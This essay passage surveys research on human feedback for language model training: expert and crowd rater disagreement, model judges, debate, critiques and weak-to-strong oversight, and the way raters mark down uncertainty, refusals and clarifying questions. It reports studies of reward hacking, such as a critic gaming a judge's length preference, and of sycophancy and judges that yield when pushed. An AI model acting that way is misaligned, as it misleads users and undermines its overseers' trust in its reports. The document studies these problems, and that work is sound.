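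In MultiPref, switching from expert to crowd raters changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. That is enough to reorder models with similar win rates, and longer rankings have more such models. Jha estimates the chance that at least one model changes place at 28% for six evenly spaced models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty.

The exact figures need some caution, because the formula doesn't really agree with resampling the real comparisons. Jha trusts the formula because both methods gave 28% for six models, but the formula's figure assumes evenly spaced models, and the real ones weren't. With their actual gaps, the formula gives about 61%, and a 38% chance that the closest pair alone would swap. Even so, a stable ranking of six models is weak evidence that a long leaderboard would be stable.

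It is even weaker evidence about training labels. Reward models train on individual labels, so all 92 reversed labels affect the model. If the reversals follow a pattern, such as one group preferring a confident tone, the reward model learns to reward that tone. Jha did not train a reward model and presents this as a conjecture.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing a random 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, although the model changed its preference on 11% of those pairs. A standard accuracy check could therefore easily miss the effect of hiring different raters. Reversing the 30% of labels that were the closest calls, with the smallest score differences, nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest differences left it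 mostly intact.

### Where lay raters and experts part ways

Lay people are weakest at judging accuracy. *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to questions about inflammatory bowel disease. Physicians rated the doctors' answers as more accurate, while patients rated ChatGPT's slightly higher. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality.

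Supportive conversation is a harder case because it isn't obvious whose opinion should count. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. Three communication experts, a crowd of online workers and several language models answered the same questions about each reply. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 questions.

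In one set of conversations, experts called some replies dismissive. In 48% of the conversations with such replies, at least one crowd worker said the reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. One reply began "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something everybody has. One of four crowd workers agreed with them, while the others variously described the reply as validating, understanding or encouraging the person to say more. The average of several crowd ratings still differed from the experts' ratings.

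But for some conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies, and the crowd's ratings were closer to theirs than the experts' were on six of the nine questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that support-seekers and crowd workers both inflate their ratings out of politeness. Still, several of the questions are about how far a reply would make the support-seeker feel understood or cared for, and the support-seeker is the best judge of that. Experts may be better at recognising good practice but worse at predicting how a reply will feel.

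The gap also depends on which answers people compare. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers compared human-written passages with AI-written ones. When the AI worked from a prompt with examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while the general readers preferred the AI's. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports that the gap between expert and lay judgements of quality fell from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7 after the AI was trained further on books by the author whose style it was imitating. Because training changes the answers, a gap measured beforehand may change too.

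### How far experts agree with one another

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 language model answers to invented messages about mental health. After a 90-minute session to align their standards, they scored eight qualities, each on a 5-point scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight qualities, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

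The psychiatrists agreed least on whether answers were clear about the limits of AI. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, and later explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When this psychiatrist gave a 4, the stricter one nearly always gave a 2, so the average of 3 represented neither view. The psychiatrists also disagreed most on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where a mistake could be most dangerous.

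These numbers probably overstate the problem for RLHF. This version of the intraclass correlation counts it as disagreement when one rater is consistently stricter than another, but that difference cancels out when raters compare two answers instead of scoring each one. The statistic also falls when answers are of similar quality, whoever rates them. Comparing answers doesn't remove differences in priorities, though, so the psychiatrists may still choose differently if one answer includes the reminder and the other is warmer.

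Some of the disagreement may come from missing facts. One psychiatrist told the researchers that the same answer could be perfect for one patient and harmful for another, so each rater had to imagine the patient. Supplying the patient's circumstances might reduce this disagreement, but it wouldn't settle whether a chatbot must always say that it is an AI.

Asking for comparisons doesn't guarantee agreement either. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, hired five experts, most with doctorates, to rank long research reports written by AI systems. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55% of pairs, with a tie called by only one of them counted as a disagreement. One expert's rankings mostly followed how relevant and complete a report was, while another gave much more weight to whether citations supported the claims.

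Experts can be consistent with themselves even when they disagree with one another. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had experts score about 300 AI-generated product ideas, and agreement on exact scores was often close to zero. Yet a model judge generally predicted an expert's scores better after seeing that expert's past scores than after seeing other experts' scores. Agreement looked higher on which ideas were above average, but some of the reported overlap values are close to the roughly 0.33 expected if two experts each picked half the ideas at random.

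Whether experts stay consistent over time is less clear. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rescore some business proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest changed by one point. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, but its percentages are all whole eighths, so there may have been as few as eight. When Lin and colleagues gave a small language model each expert's written criteria, it matched the expert's scores less well for seven of the nine experts. The experts wrote the criteria after scoring, so the criteria may not describe how they decided.

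### Choice blindness

Raters may hold some preferences so loosely that they don't notice when their choices are reversed. Wu asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI answers each. After half of the choices, a new page showed only the chosen answer and asked why they had chosen it. For four of each person's pairs, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labelled as the one they had selected. Participants did not point out 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

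In one case, a participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The next page showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The experiment is better evidence that a reason given after a choice may not be what led to it than that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swap happened after the choice, so an ordinary labelling project would have recorded the original preference correctly. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons, and some noticed a swap without objecting. Wu tested online workers on general topics, not specialists in their own field. A pharmacist who had just rejected ibuprofen for someone on warfarin would probably notice if the page claimed the opposite.

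### Which group model judges resemble

A model judge is much cheaper than an expert, but it may share the crowd's preferences. Jha had three open-weight models judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair in both orders. Among comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict both times, all three judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. In Jha's planned main analysis, which included all comparisons, the gap was only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the judges it could be due to chance. The order of the answers mattered more than either group's preferences, and swapping it reversed between 24% and 45% of verdicts.

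An older study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), found a larger difference. In it, people and GPT-4 compared answers to 25 questions about diet and 25 about mental health.

| Agreement on which answer was better overall | Diet | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
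| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |

Szymanski and colleagues suggest that models judge as lay people do because developers train them mainly on lay people's preferences. Jha raises a similar possibility but couldn't test it, because the makers of the three model judges don't reveal enough about their training data. In a related finding, Hwang and colleagues' model judge agreed with experts' preferences on 65% of pairs when the questions were near the expert's field, and on 57% when experts had written the questions about topics they knew intimately. The two sets contained only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference could be due to chance.

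Kumar and colleagues found the opposite in their study of supportive conversations. Their model judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and much better than the crowd did. This may be because the judge was given worked examples and asked narrow questions, such as whether a reply encouraged the person to elaborate. A judge asked "Which answer is better overall?" has to decide what matters, and may fall back on the preferences it learned in training.

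Model judges can also be too easy to persuade. When Wu told 13 of them that the answer they had rejected was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical judge reversed its verdict 91% of the time. A judge's agreement after a developer disputes its verdict may therefore be poor evidence that the developer is right.

### The arithmetic of a mixed pool

Many projects can afford a few experts among a larger number of lay raters. Suppose that, on questions like the one about ibuprofen, experts pick the expert answer 80% of the time and lay raters pick it 40% of the time. If experts supply 10% of the labels, the share of labels favouring the expert answer is

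0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44%

The lay majority still wins. To find the share of experts needed to break even, divide the distance between the lay rate and 50% by the distance between the lay rate and the expert rate:

(50% − 40%) / (80% − 40%) = 25%

Small changes around that point have a large effect when the drift penalty β is weak. The last column shows how often the optimal policy would give the expert answer at β = 0.1, again starting from equal probabilities.

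| Labels that come from experts | Labels favouring the expert answer | Optimal policy gives the expert answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 44% | 8% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 52% | 69% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |

Collecting more labels from the same pool doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of 44%, which is still below half. A single label from the 10% pool favours the expert answer 44% of the time, a majority vote of 11 labels about 34% of the time, and a majority vote of 101 labels only about 11% of the time. More labels reduce random noise, which here sometimes produced the right answer by luck.

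The rates in this example are invented, and the break-even share is sensitive to them. If experts choose the expert answer only 60% of the time, they have to supply half the labels to break even. If lay raters choose it more than half the time, most labels will favor it without any experts. Tools that help lay raters check an answer would raise their rate, and weighting raters by skill would make each expert count for more, so either could lower the number of experts needed.

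### Using a small number of experts well

Spreading experts evenly over all questions is usually wasteful. If 10% of prompts depend on specialist knowledge, a budget for expert labels on 10% of prompts would cover all of them. On these prompts, 80% of labels would then favour the expert answer, compared with 44% under an even spread. Lay raters can label the rest, including questions about how an answer feels to people like them.

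A designer can find out which prompts need an expert by having experts and lay raters label the same random sample, then looking for subjects where the two groups regularly disagree about which answer is better. The sample can also be used to estimate the two rates in the break-even formula, if the expert answer has been settled separately, for instance by a panel that discusses each case. The experts should know the particular subject. Someone with a graduate degree in biology might count as an expert in a general project but not know which painkillers are safe with warfarin.

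Each stored label should include an anonymous identifier for the rater and the rater's training. Jha tried to repeat the comparison on two other public collections but couldn't, because no two people had rated the same item in one, and the raters' identities had been discarded from the other. If a model judge replaces some raters, the designer should show it each pair in both orders and report its agreement with experts separately from its agreement with lay people.

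When experts disagree, it is worth asking a few of them why before averaging their labels. In a medical case, more details about the patient may resolve the disagreement. But if the experts disagree about what a chatbot should do for its users, the designers need to choose a policy and tell the raters what it is.

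## Helping raters judge answers beyond their own knowledge

Even a well-chosen group of raters will see answers that none of them could have written. RLHF can still reward those answers, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. A rater who would never have thought of drug interactions can read "ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding in people who take blood thinners" and confirm it in a minute on a health service's website.

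Training can turn that small advantage into a large one, even if the policy gives the better answer only occasionally at first. Suppose it mentions the interaction in one answer out of ten, and raters who look it up prefer that answer to the usual one 80% of the time. The formula for the optimal policy then gives the better answer a probability of 64% at β = 0.5, although no rater could have written it.

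*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as taking advantage of evaluation being easier than demonstration. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compares this gap to problems in computer science whose solutions are easier to verify than to find. One of the paper's test tasks is a logic puzzle with many conditions. Finding values that satisfy all of them can take a long search, but a single broken condition proves a proposed solution wrong.

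The advantage shrinks when the fault is something the answer leaves out. Every claim in "yes, ibuprofen is fine for a headache, take it with food" is true for most adults. To find the fault, a rater has to think of the people for whom ibuprofen is dangerous, which is most of the work of writing a good answer. A source can help raters check for omissions. In the study by Saunders and colleagues, raters judged summaries alongside the original text, and most of the faults that models pointed out to them were omissions. A leaflet listing who should avoid ibuprofen would help in the same way with the headache answer, but the rater still couldn't learn from it what medicines this particular person takes.

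### The sandwiching test

Researchers test aids for raters with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts then score the result. Cotra's example was testing whether people with no clinical training could get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or consulting the medical literature. An aid that works in these tests might also work on tasks that no expert can check.

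The most direct recent test was discouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people answer two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to GPT-3.5, but they would have done better by copying the model, which scored 75% alone. In a second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question researching answers from GPT-4, which were also right 75% of the time. Half received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. They scored 73%, and the rest scored 74%. Research made both groups more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

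An earlier experiment had more encouraging results. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) let people question a chat model freely before they answered.

| Task | People alone | Model alone, best method | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from many subjects | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Questions on long stories, with a time limit | 49% | 67% | 77% |

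The experiment relaxed the sandwiching design in several ways. Answer keys replaced the experts, and participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real raters never do. The results for each task come from four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth person who had done very well without help.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations about exam questions and found that people were less likely to be right when they exchanged more than one message with the model. They suggest that people answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise copied the model. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, but it loses its advantage over the model once the model can correctly answer every question the person can. The evidence that people used this strategy is suggestive at best, since they probably talk longer about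 harder questions, and the strategy doesn't explain the gain on the stories. Still, any test of an aid should compare assisted raters with the model alone as well as with unassisted raters.

### Model-written critiques

Before giving a verdict, a rater can read a critique, which is a comment that points out faults in an answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested when critiques help a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. In both conditions, one model solved a programming problem or visual puzzle and defended its solution; in one, a critic also said whether it agreed and why. Adding the critic raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings. It made no measurable difference in the other two.

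The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Most of the gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. The judge mainly became better at rejecting wrong solutions, which is valuable in training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the policy for it.

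The form of help that human raters get matters a great deal. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check factual sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different amounts of help from an AI fact-checker. They looked most closely at 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure. The fact-checker was right on 60.5% of these, and unassisted workers were right on 69.3%. Showing workers the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found raised their accuracy to 73.3%. Adding its reasoning, verdict or confidence brought no significant further improvement. Workers who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than unassisted workers when the fact-checker was right, but worse when it was wrong.

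In a later round, after the workers had gained experience, those without assistance were more accurate than before. Even quotations no longer gave a significant benefit, and the full output with verdict and confidence made workers less accurate. A developer who introduces an aid for new raters therefore has to test it again once they have had practice.

The older experiments show how critiques can change training labels. Saunders and colleagues gave some raters eight model-written critiques of each summary, and they found about 50% more faults than raters without them. Some of those faults could have been false alarms, so the researchers also had people plant a flaw in some summaries. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. Raters also gave model-written summaries an average of 4.9 out of 7 with critiques and 5.6 without, so a reward model trained on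 the assisted ratings would learn a stricter standard.

McAleese and colleagues used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs, then rated critiques partly by whether they caught those bugs. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. It sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than it did alone and caught about as many real bugs.

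A model asked to find faults will usually list some, but they may not be the important ones. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), an annotator read 100 model-written reviews of claims with a known flaw. Every review raised some concern, but 56 missed the known flaw. The researchers drew this sample to check an automatic grader, so 56% isn't an estimate of how often models fail in general. Still, raters shouldn't mark an answer down just because a model has criticized it.

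### Debate before a less informed judge

In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge chooses between them. Researchers often compare this with a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time.

In the newest experiment with people, the debaters had no private documents. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technical developments. About half started with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after). But the debate group had more room to improve because it started well below the 50% expected from guessing, and it finished only modestly above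 50%.

Model judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. Weaker judges may do better with less conflict. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two advisers worked through their disagreements together. This beat debate by 6.3 points for the weakest judge but did slightly worse for stronger ones.

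The largest gains come from debates in which the debaters can read a document that the judge can't. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used long stories from QuALITY, a collection also used in the disputed experiment by Wen and colleagues. The debaters could quote the story, and software marked each quotation that matched the text exactly.

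| Judge | No help | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

More persuasive debaters made model judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points to a likely reason. In an earlier study with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent can quote what the adviser left out. This suggests that much of debate's benefit comes from getting hidden facts to the judge. Carro and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that when the judge can already see everything, debate doesn't consistently beat a judge who answers alone.

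These experiments measured judges' accuracy, but a developer also needs to know what happens when a policy trains against the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports training a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the policy's reward rose while its accuracy eventually fell, which is over-optimisation. In a second setup, the same model also played a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, and it stayed near its peak for much longer with the critic.

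In early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length, writing longer and longer critiques and winning on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Also, everything needed to check a mathematical solution is in the problem itself, which isn't true of the headache question.

### Training a strong model on weaker labels

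Another approach leaves the raters' mistakes in the labels and relies on a more capable model to learn something better from them. Burns and colleagues introduced this weak-to-strong training in 2023. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, they first trained a small model on correct labels, to stand in for a limited human rater. They trained a larger model on the small model's labels, and another copy of the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The measure of success is

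share of the gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 75% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. Kenton and colleagues use a similar measure for debate. Their policy reached 77.3% when trained with an answer key, so adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key.

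A student model can outperform its supervisor because it may already represent the relevant distinction better, and imperfect labels are enough to show it which distinction to use. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by adding a training term that reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions. *DC-W2S* (2026) extends the approach to judging steps of biological reasoning, and selects the more useful examples from a set with noisy labels.

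The kind of mistake raters make matters more than the number, because a student can average out random errors but tends to learn a mistake that most raters share, such as preferring the ibuprofen answer. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a mathematical argument that if both the student's starting knowledge and the weak labels have systematic errors, combining them generally won't produce the right answer, however much data there is.

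### What these aids can do for the headache question

If the rater can see warfarin on the medication list but doesn't know what it is, all three aids could help. The rater can learn from a critique that warfarin is a blood thinner, then look that up. In a debate, the side arguing for paracetamol has a strong incentive to mention it. A strong student model that is given the list may have learned enough about the interaction to avoid reproducing some of the raters' bad labels.

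If the helper can read the list but the rater can't, the rater again can't tell a real prescription from an invented one. Software that checks the helper's quotations against the pharmacy's record would solve that problem, and Khan and colleagues used this kind of check in their experiment. An opponent with access to the same record can also point out the warfarin if the helper leaves it out.

When nobody knows that the person takes a blood thinner, a good critic can still point out that ibuprofen is dangerous for some people and that the answer should have asked about other medicines. This gives the rater general knowledge they may lack. But the critic could raise similar concerns about stomach ulcers, kidney disease and late pregnancy, and a rater who rewards every such point will train the policy to write long lists of warnings. Two debaters could argue about how likely the person is to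 take a blood thinner, but neither could find out whether they do.

Weak-to-strong training has the same limit, which the formula doesn't show. The ceiling model is trained on correct labels, but it sees only the question, so it can't tell which askers take a blood thinner. A student that recovered 100% of the gap would still do worse than a pharmacist who had seen the medication list.

Assistance can give raters knowledge they lack or pass on facts from the case record, but it can't supply facts about the case that nobody has. A designer who has the record should show it to both the helper and the rater. For questions that cross specialities, it can also help to ask an expert which answers are wrong instead of which is best, as *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes. For example, a pharmacist can rule out ibuprofen for someone on warfarin without being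 able to diagnose the headache.

Before using any aid to produce training labels, the designer should test it on questions that experts have already settled, and record the accuracy of raters alone, the aid alone and the two together. The results should be split by whether the aid was right, because an average can hide cases where raters adopted its mistakes. For some questions, the designer should withhold the decisive fact from everyone and check whether assisted raters favour answers that ask for it or just become more confident.

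## Kinds of good judgement that raters mark down

If nobody has told the chatbot about the blood thinner, the best reply to the headache question is probably to ask what other medicines the person takes. A rater may still prefer "yes, ibuprofen is fine, take it with food", because it answers the question. Experts often lose approval in this way by admitting doubt, declining to answer, asking before advising, telling people they are wrong or leaving things out. RLHF makes a model do less of whatever raters mark down, including things a good specialist would do.

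### Prendergast's yes men

The economist Canice Prendergast described the general problem in "A Theory of 'Yes Men'" (1993). In Prendergast's model, a firm can't measure the quality of a worker's report directly, so it pays the worker according to how well the report matches the manager's own opinion. The worker has some evidence about the truth and some idea of what the manager thinks, and shades the report towards the manager's view because agreement raises their pay.

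Suppose a worker estimates from research that a product will sell 100 units, and the manager has a hunch that it will sell 140. The two estimates are equally reliable.

| What the worker knows about the manager's hunch | Worker's best estimate of sales | Report that pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| A rumour that it is 140, which adds as much error again | 113 | 127 |
| That it is exactly 140 | 120 | 140 |

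Workers do best by being honest if they can't guess the manager's opinion, but by repeating it if they know it exactly, in which case the manager learns nothing new. Prendergast concludes that tying pay to the manager's opinion makes workers research harder but report less honestly, so weaker incentives are sometimes better for firms.

A model trained with RLHF can pick up raters' opinions. It can often tell what a user thinks from the user's message, and it can learn what raters like in general, such as a confident tone, from thousands of preference labels. Prendergast's worker shades the report on purpose, but a model can learn to shade its answers without intending to if training gives shaded answers higher scores. A stricter drift penalty β works a little like a weaker pay incentive, although it also preserves any bad habits the starting model has.

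### Stating real uncertainty

Raters who can't check an answer can still tell how confident it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how much this misleads people. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either cautious or authoritative. Crowd workers marked factual errors, and the researchers checked a subset themselves. The crowd workers found fewer errors than the researchers did, by 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for answers written without such instructions and 22 for authoritative ones. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality also had a correlation of 0.68.

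The cautious instructions told the models to respond "as if you are unfamiliar with the topic", so their answers expressed artificial doubt about everything. The experiment is good evidence that raters overlook errors in confident answers, but weaker evidence that they would mark down a doctor who is sure of nine points and doubtful about the tenth. The correlation could also mean that better answers sound more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Cohere's Command 52B sounded less assertive than Meta's Llama 2 at the same rated quality, so a model can earn good ratings with less assertive answers.

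A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before they are trained to follow instructions, but that training and RLHF make calibration worse, even when accuracy improves. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites 2025 research suggesting that preference training concentrates probability on the favoured answer at the expense of others that may be right. Something similar happened in the ibuprofen example, where a 70% majority among raters became near-certainty in the policy when β was small.

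Raters' approval can't be the only cause of models' overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that training on problems with checkable answers also makes models more overconfident, although no rater judges the answers. This is likely because such training rewards a correct answer equally whether the model was sure of it or guessed.

One remedy is to reward calibration directly. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes a penalty equal to the gap between the model's confidence and the result, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. This penalty would favour overconfidence. If a model is right 70% of the time, its average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 when it states 70% confidence, but only 0.30 when it states 100%. Squaring the gap, as in the Brier score used to grade weather forecasts, solves this because the average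 penalty falls to 0.21 at 70% confidence and stays at 0.30 at 100%. Both versions require somebody to know the right answer, which is often impossible for open questions.

### Declining to answer

Sometimes a model has too little information to justify any answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites the argument that most benchmarks encourage guessing because "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer.

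Raters can create a similar incentive. Suppose they approve of every right answer and half of the wrong ones, which is roughly how often raters approved of wrong programs in the study by Wen and colleagues after the model was trained. A model that guesses and is right only 30% of the time would then win approval 65% of the time. If raters approve of "I don't know" less often than that, the model wins more approval by guessing.

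Hosking and colleagues found that refusing to answer lowered overall ratings more than any other fault they measured, including factual errors. But they counted only refusals of reasonable requests, such as summarising a news article, so raters were right to mark them down. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about justified refusals. One of its tests is a general benchmark in which reward models compare two responses to a question about some documents. In about 50 of the pairs, the documents don't contain the answer, so the response that declines is the right choice. Skywork-Reward, an open reward model, preferred it in only 2% of these pairs. Two other specialist judging models preferred it in 32% and 50%, no better than chance.

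Franzone and colleagues improved a small open model, Ministral-8B, by training it further on pairs from this benchmark and from a new set about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Its preference for justified refusals rose from 30% to 78%. Its preference for an answer when the documents contained one also rose, from 74% to 93%, so it hadn't simply learned to favour refusals.

The legal pairs were of little use until the researchers rewrote them. Where declining was right, the refusals averaged 12 tokens and the rejected answers averaged 104, so a model could learn to prefer short responses instead of learning to judge the evidence. After the researchers made the lengths more similar, accuracy on the legal test rose from 66% to 85%. They apparently rewrote the test pairs in the same way, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with the new wording.

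Language models supplied the legal labels, following a rule that any refusal beats any attempted answer when the documents are insufficient. This rule could rank a lawyer's answer such as "these documents don't settle it, but courts usually look at the following" below a bare refusal. Designers should let raters reward partial answers that make clear what is not known.

### Asking a question first

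A clarifying question is hard to rate because its value depends on what happens next. The ibuprofen answer looks complete, while "Do you take any other medicines?" hasn't helped the user yet. This may be one reason models don't ask more often. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Claude models asked most often, on up to about 5% of ambiguous questions.

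Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose labelling the exchange one turn later. They start with a question that different people mean differently, and a known right answer for each person. A language model plays each person and replies to the clarifying question, and the system then gives its final answer. The clarifying question's score is the share of people who got the answer they needed. A direct answer's score is the share of people it suits. If the scores are equal, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions.

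If ten people ask about ibuprofen and one of them takes a blood thinner, a direct answer suits the other nine. Asking what other medicines they take can lead to the right answer for all ten, so asking is better, even though a rater who saw only the first reply might have preferred the direct answer.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on factual questions that people had typed into Google. The F1 scores below measure, from 0 to 100, how well a system's answers match the ones people wanted.

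| Starting model | Answers directly | Always asks, before preference training | Always asks, trained with an ordinary reward model | Always asks, trained on the simulated next turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Simulating the next turn gained 4.4 to 5.6 points over an ordinary reward model. The systems in the last three columns always ask a question, so this gain comes from asking better questions, not from choosing when to ask. The researchers also trained a version that could choose whether to ask. With Llama 2, its choices matched 54% of human labels of which questions were ambiguous, compared with 52% for random choices.

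The labels also don't measure how much a question helps. Asking about medicines would rank above the direct answer even if it helped only one person in ten thousand. A designer would need to deduct for the time each question takes, and give more weight to preventing a bleed than a minor annoyance. Real people may also be less helpful than the simulated ones, who had been given the answer they were supposed to want.

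People who see the whole exchange seem to like clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. They were more satisfied than the other half, but they spent less time checking the recommendations and accepted more of the flawed ones.

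| Recommendations accepted unchanged | Without questions | After two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Met every stated requirement | 61% | 76% |
| Broke one requirement | 39% | 52% |

Acceptance rose by similar amounts for good and flawed recommendations, so people became more lenient but seemed no worse at telling the two apart. Some of the increase was justified, because the recommendations now matched their preferences. But people were more likely to accept a recommendation that broke a requirement if the requirement concerned a topic the assistant had asked about (60%) than if it didn't (43%).

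This matters when a rater compares two complete conversations. Extra leniency should affect them about equally if both include a clarifying question, but if only one does, it may win because the person felt understood. Zheng and colleagues didn't test such comparisons, but a sensible precaution is to have a second rater check the final recommendations without seeing the conversations.

### Contradicting the user

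Disagreeing with someone risks annoying them, and a model can learn to avoid that risk. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or flatters them when honest criticism would be more useful.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being someone whom an online forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that supported or criticised that person's behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a supportive or critical chatbot. Participants rated the supportive replies 9–15% higher in quality. Supportive replies also left them more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received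 support apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received criticism.

Being less willing to apologise is a bad result only if the person was at fault. That is a fair assumption for the imagined disputes, but nobody established who was to blame in the real ones. The experiments also had no neutral reply, so people may have disliked criticism more than they liked support.

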